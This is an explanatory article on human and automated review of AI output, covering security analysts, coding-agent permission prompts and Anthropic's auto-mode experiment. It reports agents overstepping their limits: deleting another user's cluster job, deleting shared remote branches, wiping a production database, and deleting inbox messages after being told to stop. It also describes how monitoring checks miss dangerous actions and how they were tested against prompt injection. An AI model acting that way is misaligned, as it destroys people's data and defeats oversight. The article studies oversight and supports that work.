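# Human Review of AI Output in High-Impact and Cybersecurity Decisions

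## What it means for a person to review AI output

Human review of AI output means that a person assesses what an AI system has produced and can accept, change or reject it. It is one kind of guard rail, which is any measure that limits the effects of a system's output. Other kinds include technical limits and rules. Organisations use human review mostly for high-impact decisions, meaning those with serious or hard-to-reverse effects on people, money, safety or critical systems.

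Suppose a company's security software monitors employee sign-ins. At two in the morning, it detects a sign-in to an accountant's account from a country where the company has no office, followed by the download of several hundred files, and it proposes locking the account. The analyst on the night shift can accept the proposal, which prevents the accountant from working until someone unlocks the account. She can change it, for instance by ending the session and forcing a new password, or reject it because she knows the accountant is travelling. She can also ask for more evidence by phoning the accountant or checking which files left the company. If the software has proposed forty such locks in the past hour, all for people on the same new mobile network, she can stop the software altogether. A needless lock would keep an honest employee from working, while failing to lock a stolen account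 would leave the thief with access.

Researchers often use the wider term "human oversight". *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when necessary, and they succeed to the extent that they reduce the likelihood and severity of harm. Because oversight is deliberate, a colleague who happens to notice an error isn't performing it. Somebody has to assign the role and train the person who fills it.

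### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The account lock in the example has a human in the loop, which means that nothing takes effect until a person, here the analyst, approves it. The company could instead let the software lock the account after sixty seconds unless the analyst cancels. That would put a human on the loop, where the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, liken the approval to a gate and the veto to a switch, and they distinguish the two by what happens without the person. If the analyst is away, a lock that needs her approval doesn't happen, but a lock that she could have vetoed does. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role differs in kind between the two arrangements, even though the approve and cancel buttons may look much alike on her screen and an older, widely used scale of automation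 puts the arrangements on neighbouring steps.

Sources agree less on what "human in command" means. The Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), uses the term for people who set the rules and limits for a system, as when a company decides which customer questions an AI may answer by email. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) uses it to mean that people keep ultimate authority over the system, as when a researcher approves, modifies or rejects an AI's predictions of safety risks in a clinical trial. That is hard to distinguish from a human in the loop, so the portal's definition is more useful. In the account example, the person in command is the security chief who decides that the software may propose locks for ordinary accounts but must never touch the account that runs the payroll.

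All of these arrangements can be used together. A practical reason to combine them is that human intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable", according to *Human Agency and Oversight*, a page that restates the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI.

Reviewing single outputs is also a different job from reviewing the system as a whole. Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight, which corrects or halts individual outputs, from systemic oversight, which examines many outputs together and leads to retraining or redesign. They add a compliance layer that enforces regulations and contracts. For a tool that looks for bleeding in head scans, the radiologist corrects one patient's report, while a clinical safety officer watches whether the tool's performance drifts over time. An analyst who reviews proposed account locks one at a time is unlikely to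 notice that the software picks out night-shift staff far more often than anyone else. A monthly review of all the locks would reveal the pattern, but only after people had already been locked out.

### What a reviewer needs

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions, rather than a procedural formality or symbolic gesture. It defines "effective" oversight as involvement that has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes by preventing or mitigating harm, promoting fairness and making decisions more reliable and accountable. The definitions overlap considerably, but an inspector could judge much of the first by watching the reviewer work, while judging the second requires comparing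 outcomes with and without the reviewer.

Review is nominal when it exists on paper but the person does not assess the case. Baum and Laux give a clear example, in which a person who must click "approve" for every decision does so without judgement, and so is in the loop but provides no oversight. The law firm DLA Piper, commenting on a self-assessment checklist from the EDPS (2026), describes governance documents that keep a person "in the loop" when that person has limited time in the actual workflow.

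Review is real rather than nominal when the reviewer has independent information, competence, time, and authority, and can disagree without fear of a penalty.

Independent information comes first because the other conditions achieve little without it. If the analyst sees only a risk score and the software's two-line summary, she can check whether the summary is consistent but not whether it is true. To check that, she needs the raw sign-in log, the travel calendar and the telephone. An explanation generated by the system is a poor substitute. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with machine recommendations. When a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians' accuracy fell significantly.

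A competent reviewer knows the field, since hardly anyone without radiological training can dispute a reading of a brain scan. The reviewer also knows how the particular AI system tends to fail, and the EDPS recommends that training include real cases of that system's errors.

Reviewers can easily be promised time and then lose it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked experts in psychology and computer science to check an AI's grading of student tests. The participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every test and found the approach ineffective and frustrating. The evidence comes from four small workshops and shows more about how the work feels than about how many errors reviewers miss. Still, specialists who knew the material disliked checking every test,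 the method most people picture when they hear of human review.

Reviewers may lack the authority to override an algorithm in practice even when they have it formally. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Client advisers had the formal power to override it, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The EDPS also says that advisers had heavy workloads and no clear guidelines on when to depart from the result.

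Penalties for disagreeing can be much less visible than a manager's ban. Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax records against welfare claims between 2016 and 2019. Staff were formally responsible for validating the debt notices, but performance targets rewarded the number issued, and many employees processed them without proper review. The night analyst might face a similar imbalance. She is on record as responsible if she rejects a lock and the account turns out to be stolen, while accepting a needless lock only inconveniences an accountant for a morning. A sensible person with those incentives would accept nearly every recommendation.

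### Automation bias, approval fatigue and loss of skill

Even when all five conditions are met, a reviewer can perform badly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or lack of output, over other evidence. For example, an analyst who trusts the software may take the absence of alerts as proof that nobody has broken in. The EDPS connects the bias with trust in the system's apparent expertise, especially where the data are so specialised that reviewers feel unqualified to object, and notes that time pressure can make it worse. One countermeasure is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's output.

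The bias is difficult to measure from agreement rates alone. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS says this figure raises questions, but rightly draws no conclusion from it. If the system were right 95% of the time, officers who caught every error would also agree with it 95% of the time. To learn whether officers were deferring to the system, an auditor has to find the cases it got wrong and count how many of them the officers caught.

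Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when a person must approve many requests, nearly all of them harmless. The analyst may consider the first lock of the night carefully and approve the eightieth by reflex. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied operators of industrial plants, offered part of the explanation. She drew on experiments from around 1950 to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Managers had tried to keep operators attentive by making them fill in a log, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A compulsory "approve" button seems to have the same weakness.

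One remedy already used in X-ray screening is Threat Image Projection, which inserts realistic but fictional threat items at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they caught them. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making computers fail more often to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting the machine. Planted tests with immediate feedback mostly avoid that problem and give the employer a running estimate of how often each screener misses threats.

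Loss of skill happens more slowly. The idea goes back to the same 1983 paper, in which Bainbridge argued that a designer who automates a process leaves the operator with the tasks the designer could not automate, plus the job of monitoring the rest. Skills decay without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. Yet the operator has to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge also worried that the first generation of monitors relied on knowledge they had gained by doing the work by hand, which later generations could not be expected to have. The last irony Bainbridge described is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. Bainbridge proposed a short period of manual control in every shift or,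 failing that, practice on a simulator.

The paper is an argument supported by scattered studies, and some of it is about handling physical controls, which analysts don't do. The part about knowledge applies well to their work. An analyst who has only confirmed or dismissed an AI's proposals for two years has not reconstructed a break-in from raw logs in that time.

Bainbridge also objected, more radically, that if a company installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator cannot check its decisions in real time and has "an impossible task". This objection is strong when the person and the machine work from the same data, but much weaker when the reviewer can find out something the machine cannot, as the analyst does with the telephone call.

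### When review lowers the error rate

Review removes some errors and adds others, so whether it helps is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let e be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong. Let c be the catch rate, the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer stops, and let w be the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Assume that every caught error ends in a right decision and every wrong override in a wrong one. The final error rate is then

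e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

where the first term counts the errors that slip through and the second those that the reviewer introduces. Review lowers the error rate only if ec > (1 − e)w.

Suppose that the security software makes 10,000 proposals, of which 500 (5%) are wrong, and that the analyst wrongly overrides 2% of the 9,500 right ones, or 190. (These numbers are invented.) If she catches 60% of the wrong proposals, 200 remain, and adding the 190 she wrongly overrode gives 390 errors, a final error rate of 3.9%. If she is tired and catches 15%, 425 remain, and the total is 615, or 6.15%, which is worse than with no review. To break even, she must catch 38% of the wrong proposals, which makes her 19 times as likely to reject a wrong proposal as a right one.

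That ratio matters because c and w tend to move together. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers cues until the evidence seems to warrant stepping in. An analyst who becomes more suspicious will catch more errors but also overturn more good decisions. Only better evidence or better skill widens the gap between c and w. A person who approves everything has c and w both at zero, so the error rate stays the same, while the review adds a delay and some false reassurance. Researchers have measured the catch rate for people approving the commands of a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software.

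The condition becomes harder to meet as the AI improves. If the AI's error rate is 1% and the reviewer's rate of wrong overrides is still 2%, she would make the results worse even if she caught every error. To avoid this, she would have to reduce her wrong overrides to about 1%.

The formula ignores that errors also differ in severity. If a missed error did ten times the damage of a wrong override, the break-even catch rate would drop from 38% to 3.8%, and the tired analyst's review would be well worth having. A wrong override can also do more damage than a missed error, since overriding a correct lock lets the intruder keep access.

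People propose new regulation both as an alternative to human review and as a way to strengthen it. Such regulation can place duties on a system's developers or on the organisations that use it, or it can set requirements for the decision itself. A law could require the maker of the security software to test it before sale, or require the company to give its analysts the training and power to intervene (the EU's AI Act provides for human oversight of high-risk systems). It could also give every locked-out employee a right to reasons and an appeal, whether a person or the software made the decision.

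## Approving a coding agent's commands

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read and edit files, run programs and use the internet. Suppose a developer asks one to find out why an online shop's checkout fails for some customers. The model reads part of the program, issues a command that runs the tests, and uses the output to choose its next step. It may edit a file, run the tests again and continue for dozens or hundreds of steps. Many steps are shell commands, which are lines of text that instruct the computer directly. These commands can reach anything the developer has given the agent access to.

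A developer can read the finished code before using it, but the code won't show everything the agent did. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a command can delete data, and opening a file can expose secrets, without leaving any trace in the result. Agents therefore ask for permission as they work. Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's agent, still asked by default before every file change and shell command when Anthropic introduced an alternative in spring 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this default safe, but says it prevents developers from starting a large task and walking away.

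Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from March 2026, gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may go further than the user wanted in trying to finish the task. It may treat a shared system as a test system. An outsider may redirect it with instructions hidden in a web page or file, an attack called prompt injection. Or the model may pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic said it was not then seeing in practice. In an example of the first kind from the company's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster for the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although that job could have belonged to someone else.

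### The August 2026 experiment

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans would start in "auto mode". In this mode, an automated check based on a language model reviews the agent's actions instead of the developer. Safe actions go ahead. If the check blocks an action, the agent tries another approach or asks the developer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the developer goes back to making the decisions. From version 2.1.283, auto mode is the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

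Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents evidence for the change, mainly from a controlled experiment. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to take part in what they knew as a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it.

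The testers stopped the command in 143 cases (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped 6 that the check let through. By subtraction, 137 commands were stopped by both.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
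| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the tester and the check had both reviewed every command, and either could have stopped it, they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), about half a percentage point more than the check alone. Testers caught about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only about 5% (six commands) of those it missed. Six cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but they provide no evidence that people are good at catching what a machine misses.

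Testers also stopped fewer of the dangerous commands as the session went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not report whether the timing of the planted command was random, and testers who click quickly may be the ones who reach 50 prompts. Fatigue can't be the main reason testers missed dangerous commands, since those who had seen few prompts still missed about 83%. They may not have expected anything harmful, may not have understood the command, or may not have cared.

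That last possibility is the experiment's biggest weakness. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and a developer connected to her employer's customer database has much more reason to read carefully. Knowing that they were being evaluated may have made the testers more careful, but Anthropic offers no measurement of developers on their own projects for comparison. Even if real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still catch less than half as many as the check.

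A second weakness is that Anthropic does not report how often the testers or the check raised false alarms in this experiment. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In the March article, Anthropic ran the check on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. These cases are more realistic than planted commands, but with only 52 of them, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

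Anthropic also sells the product and gains when developers can leave the agent running, but it paid outside firms to attack the check. After a two-week exercise with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, and some changes to the check, the miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to hijack three of Anthropic's models by prompt injection while the check was on, and none succeeded. Neither firm compared the check with human reviewers, so the 13.6% figure comes only from Anthropic's own experiment.

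The programmer Simon Willison responded the next day in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). He accepted that the check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He especially wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt injection result.

### What developers do with permission prompts

In Anthropic's usage data, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which is consistent with the experiment. Like the Spanish police officers' 95% agreement with their risk tool, this rate proves little by itself. The experiment's planted command provided a case in which approval was certainly wrong, which the usage data lack.

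Users' settings are better evidence of how much they value the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow the agent to run programs in languages such as Python, which is almost as permissive in practice because a program can do nearly anything. (It is unclear from Anthropic's wording whether these are shares of all users or of those who wrote a rule.) About 62% of users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. For many developers, then, there was no human review for the automated check to replace.

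In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle files, user review played a part in 105 of 290 reports of problems. In 80 of them, the user had turned off approval prompts, and in 31 the prompt had given the user too little information to judge the action.

Anthropic's remaining comparison measured harm in real use. The company examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026, using only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 corresponds to deleting rows from a production database, one that a live service depends on. Of these sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4%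 of those with the automated check.

This comparison is much weaker than the experiment, because developers chose the mode themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of accounts from Anthropic's customers, includes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches to checking each action by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. If many developers do this, manual sessions will include more of the work in which severe harm is possible, and the 6.3% could exceed the 2.4% even if manual approval and the check stopped the same share of dangerous actions. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm in ordinary use. Finally, a model did the grading, and it may misjudge what a user agreed to in the same way as the model that runs the check, and so overlook some of the check's failures.

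### Independent evidence since August

Independent researchers have published related work but have not repeated the experiment. The closest study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as answering invitations and booking an airport ride. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions, more than four times the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers stopped.

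Several differences could explain this. Yan described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money, whereas a shell command can be cryptic even to a professional. The session lasted only minutes. More than a third of the actions were overreach, so participants had good reason to stay suspicious. The overreach also ranged from trivial to serious. Of the 34 participants, 30 allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 12 allowed the assistant to permanently delete an old timesheet. The study suggests that people can review an agent's actions fairly well when they understand them and expect problems.

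They also blocked about 6% of the actions that the task required. By the break-even rule for human review, a reviewer with those two rates prevents more wrong decisions than she causes only if more than 9% of the actions are overreach, and in Yan's simulation 39% were. Clearly dangerous commands are surely much rarer than 9% in ordinary coding, so a reviewer this suspicious would mostly block harmless work. That can still be worthwhile if a single missed command would destroy a database.

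In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 working developers who used coding agents, and 64% said that they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So reading code carefully and reading permission requests carefully appear to be separate habits.

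Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. These results are self-reported, and approving a familiar, low-risk command without close review can be reasonable. Still, the survey makes it harder to dismiss the 13.6% as a result of testers being bored.

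### Whether agents wear down their overseers

If review is this weak, one response is to automate it, as Anthropic has largely done. Another is to blame the design of the review. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) take the second view in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that current agents degrade the abilities that oversight requires. Two of the three work at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and the third works at the research institute Data & Society.

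They argue that the developer has two roles, since she wants the checkout fixed and must also judge whether each step towards fixing it is correct and safe. The agent produces plans, commands and intermediate results faster than she can read them, and she may not be able to get a reliable answer about why it changed course. So she relies on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is right because it passes its tests. They also argue that over months she loses skill, as Bainbridge described in plant operators.

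Mitchell and colleagues then argue that careless approvals can affect how agents are trained, a problem Bainbridge could not have foreseen. Companies use approvals and other signs of user satisfaction to evaluate their agents and, in some cases, to train the underlying models. A tired user approves fluent explanations without checking them. If developers treat those approvals as evidence of good work, training will favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which will tire or lull the next user into approving still more.

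The evidence for these steps is uneven. The survey by Wu and colleagues is consistent with the double role and the volume of material. In it, 83% of developers said agents reduced their workload, but 63% found at least half of ten supervision tasks very or extremely demanding. The loss of skill is less certain. Anthropic's testers got worse within a single session, which suggests that their attention flagged rather than that they lost expertise, and some of the research that Mitchell and colleagues cite is about other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a risk and give no example of it happening with a coding agent.

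They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise. I don't think this reply is decisive. Wu and colleagues cite records from Claude Code showing that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. Some developers may be adapting by moving from "in the loop", where they approve each action, to "on the loop", where they watch the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. It is unclear whether they step in soon enough to prevent a deletion.

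Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations and logs would help but not solve the problem, because an alert person still has to read them. They also argue that nobody has demonstrated a model so well behaved that it needs no oversight, and that training models on ratings from worn-out users could make matters worse.

Some of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose are for the companies that build agents. An agent could require a developer to write down her own view before it shows a recommendation, or ask her at a risky moment which assumption her approval rests on. It could also finish a logical unit of work before asking for review, so that she judges related changes together. Automated checks could handle whatever does not need human judgement. Mitchell and colleagues are therefore not opposed to the kind of tool that Anthropic built, only to relying on tools alone.

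Other safeguards would have to come from employers, who could rotate people between supervising agents and working unaided, enforce breaks, and stop rewarding staff simply for how much they produce. They could separate the person who approves an action from the person who benefits from it, since these are usually the same person when a developer supervises her own agent. They could also plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, just as X-ray screeners are tested with fictional threats. Anthropic's experiment was in effect one round of such testing, and an employer could run it continuously and give reviewers feedback. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results.

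Most of these remedies have support from older research on automation, but not from trials with coding agents. The ones that add friction face a difficulty because developers already switch off the simplest form, the approval prompt. Mitchell and colleagues also concede that users may dislike systems designed to curb their overreliance. A question that makes someone think is probably useful if it appears five times a day, but not if it appears five hundred times.

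### Reviewing plans and reviewing commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

A developer can judge a plan because it is in ordinary language, it comes before the work, and she knows what she wanted, which the model can only infer. To judge a command, she has to predict its effects, often with little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial agents show the raw command on a single line, the least informative presentation in use. A command that runs a setup script looks routine, but a user who approves it authorises whatever the script contains.

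Plans also suit the corrections developers most want to make. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 51% because it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A rejected command may therefore be neither a caught error nor a wrong override, since a developer may reject a harmless command simply because she would do the job another way. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that agents distinguish the rejection of one action from the rejection of a whole approach. They also advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may only be tired.

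The 39% does not measure how often users catch dangerous steps, because many rejections are probably requests for a different design and Anthropic did not plant a dangerous step in a plan to see who would notice. A plan may also be sound when the command that carries it out is not. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program's code). A plan to delete old branches would have looked fine, but the agent deleted branches from the shared remote copy, when the user may have meant only those on his own machine.

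Similar failures have destroyed data elsewhere. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2025 report in the trade publication eWeek that an agent from the software company Replit wiped a production database. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it deleted messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. Her instruction was only text that the model could fail to follow, whereas a permission prompt enforced by the surrounding software would at least have halted the deletion until she answered.

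Anthropic's log also records attempted migrations, or structural changes, on a production database. The company responded to the logged incidents by designing the automated check to block similar kinds of actions, rather than by showing people more prompts. It later gave the check information about unsaved work before any command that could discard it. It also specified that the check should never approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. Anthropic reports that the check has since stopped an agent inside the company from shutting down processes across roughly two thousand units of a computing cluster.

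It therefore makes sense for people to review the plan and the finished code, and for an automated check to handle routine commands in between. Neither human review would have saved the branches, because the plan looked harmless and reading the code afterwards does not restore what a command has deleted. Technical limits prevent such losses more dependably. According to Vorwerck, engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, forbid the most dangerous commands in their settings. Willison would rather keep agents away from data and tools they could use to do harm. Developers seem to want something similar. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, 59% of the answers mentioned limits on the agent, a clear view of its actions, or a way to undo them.

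When work has to touch production systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. In March it had written that for someone who approves every action carefully, the check was "arguably a regression". The recommendation depends on reviewers being far better than the average tester, and showing them fewer prompts may not make them that good. In another arm of Yan's simulation, a model approved eight routine actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. Participants blocked 53.9% of the seven, no more than participants who had to review every action.

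Giving developers better information looks more promising. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs, line-by-line displays of changes, less often approved destructive commands or changes to production settings. Careful developers may be more likely to inspect diffs in the first place, so Wu and colleagues only hypothesize that previewing a command's effects would improve decisions. A preview would show the developer fixing the checkout that the next command deletes 40,000 customer records from the live database, and whether a backup exists.

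## Automated response in security operations centres

A security operations centre (SOC) is a team that monitors an organisation's computers, networks and accounts for signs of a break-in and responds when it finds one. Some organisations run the whole centre themselves, while others hire a security firm for part of the work. SOC analysts face a time pressure that a developer supervising a coding agent usually doesn't, because an intruder may continue the attack while they decide whether to approve an action.

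### One alert, from detection to recovery

The company's sign-in service, laptops and firewalls all send records to a central log system, where rules and statistical models compare them with known attacks and with each account's usual behaviour. In the earlier example of the two o'clock sign-in to the accountant's account, the unfamiliar country followed by several hundred downloads sets off an alert. Machine learning was already part of this work before language models arrived, according to *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025). The analyst can't assess activity that sets off no alert, although she can ask for the rules to change. Employees notice some of this activity. In a survey of 444 security staff, 77% said that reports from users trigger a response from their team, and 78% said the same of automated alerts from the log system (Crowley, *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*,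 2026).

The next step is triage, in which a first-line analyst quickly judges whether the alert deserves more attention. AI can rank the queue, attach a verdict such as "probably malicious", or close the alert. The analyst can overrule a ranking or a verdict, but she won't get to assess an alert the software has closed unless someone goes back through the closed ones.

If the alert is not dismissed at triage, an analyst investigates what happened and how far it went. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a common sequence at a university's centre, where two of the researchers worked as analysts. The analyst looks up a suspicious outside address in threat databases, searches the logs for the internal address that contacted it, finds out which device held that internal address at the time, and identifies the device's owner. Analysts spent much of a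 shift copying values between browser tabs. An AI agent can now run the whole sequence and draft the report. The analyst can ask for more evidence, correct the conclusion, or add a fact that none of the tools have, such as that the accountant is at a conference abroad.

Containment means ending a session, locking an account, disconnecting a laptop from the network or blocking an address. Software carries out these steps, either automatically or after an analyst approves them. Containment is the first stage at which a mistake affects people outside the centre.

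During recovery, staff reset the password, remove anything the intruder installed, restore damaged files and give the accountant her access back. AI can draft the incident report and suggest which other machines to check. A person has to judge whether the intruder is gone, because reopening the account too early undoes the containment.

### Alert volumes and the speed of intruders

In *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, Fuchs (2026) writes that large companies receive more than 3,000 alerts a day. SANS, the training institute that published the paper, gives an example in which 4,500 alerts a day, at ten minutes each, would occupy nearly 94 analysts working without breaks. TandemTrace, a vendor, sponsored the paper.

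Estimates of how many alerts nobody examines differ widely. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, a vendor's survey, gives an average of 28% and a median of 22%. Fuchs writes that nearly half go uninvestigated in many organisations, and The Hacker News (2026) reports a vendor's figure of about 60%. Differing definitions may explain part of the gap, since one survey could count an alert closed by software as handled and another could count it as unreviewed. The companies behind these figures also gain when the problem looks large. But even by the lowest figure, nobody examines about a fifth of alerts, so AI triage of those alerts would not replace any existing examination. According to Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026), 60% of the 250 professionals in Prophet's survey said that an alert nobody had investigated later became a material incident.

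Security firms use "breakout time" for the time between an intruder's first entry and the move to other machines. The vendor CrowdStrike put the 2025 average at 29 minutes, according to CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike says attackers are moving through networks in under 30 minutes*, and the fastest case at 27 seconds, according to Security Today's *AI Arms Race Accelerates as Cyber Breakout Times Drop to Seconds* (2026). The vendor ReliaQuest's *2026 Annual Cyber-Threat Report* gives an average of 34 minutes, down from 48 a year earlier, and a fastest time of 4 minutes. The two firms see different victims, so their similar averages give some reason to trust the figures.

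Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026*, which draws on investigations by its security firm Mandiant, gives the median time between one criminal group's break-in and the hand-off to a second group, which may then deploy ransomware. That time fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Google Cloud (2026) concludes that triage at human speed is obsolete, but the hand-off is so quick partly because the first group increasingly installs the second group's software during the initial infection. The figure is a good reason to take minor-looking alerts seriously, but it does not mean that intruders reach other machines in 22 seconds.

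Some intruders move slowly, and faster containment can't help until they set off an alert. Mandiant found that the median time to discover an intruder rose from 11 days to 14, largely because of espionage and North Korean IT workers.

### How analysts work with AI

Singh and colleagues analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts in the operations centre of the security firm eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts mostly asked what a command does (31% of queries) or asked for help with wording (22%). They asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4% of queries. CSIRO (2025), the Australian science agency that analysed the data, takes this to mean that analysts preferred evidence and context to direct answers.

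Another plausible explanation is that the model rarely had enough information to reach a verdict, because it had no access to eSentire's internal systems and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data. The study did not measure accuracy or time saved, and a single analyst sent about 600 of the queries. It shows what analysts asked a chatbot two or three years ago, when the chatbot could not investigate anything. By 2026, 79% of Crowley's respondents used AI or machine learning, though only 36% had made it a defined part of their operations.

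Controlled trials come mainly from Microsoft, which sells the tools it tested. In an early trial with 149 novices, those with Microsoft's Security Copilot assistant worked about 26% faster and 7% more accurately than those without it. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports this result and notes that nobody has independently replicated it.

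A later trial is more informative because it included AI mistakes. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a Microsoft agent that sorts emails employees have reported as possible phishing (fraudulent messages that try to steal passwords or install malicious software). Bono gave 167 outside analysts queues of 25 real emails and paid them based on speed and accuracy. Of these, 52 worked without AI. Another 56 saw the agent's verdicts and short explanations, with the emails it considered malicious at the front of the queue. The remaining 59 got the same order but did not know that an agent had produced it. The agent had made no errors on the sampled emails, so Bono reversed its verdicts on one malicious and one harmless email in each queue.

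In the headline result, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without it. Bono calculated this for the product's normal workflow, in which the agent closes the emails it classifies as harmless and analysts never see them. Removing those emails from the analysts' queue accounts for 83% of the gain. Bono also assumed that the agent makes no mistakes. With error rates close to Microsoft's internal measurements, and with more malicious emails in the queue, the figure fell to 3.1. Analysts who went through the whole queue took about 50 seconds per email with the agent and 57 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

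False alarms fell sharply in the same workflow when analysts had an imperfect AI agent. Of the emails they flagged, 88% were malicious, compared with 42% for unaided analysts. Analysts caught 79% of malicious emails without AI and 70% with the imperfect agent, but this difference too could be due to chance.

The table gives the share of emails that analysts classified correctly when they reviewed the whole queue.

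| Email | Agent's verdict | With agent's verdict | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 86% | 65% |
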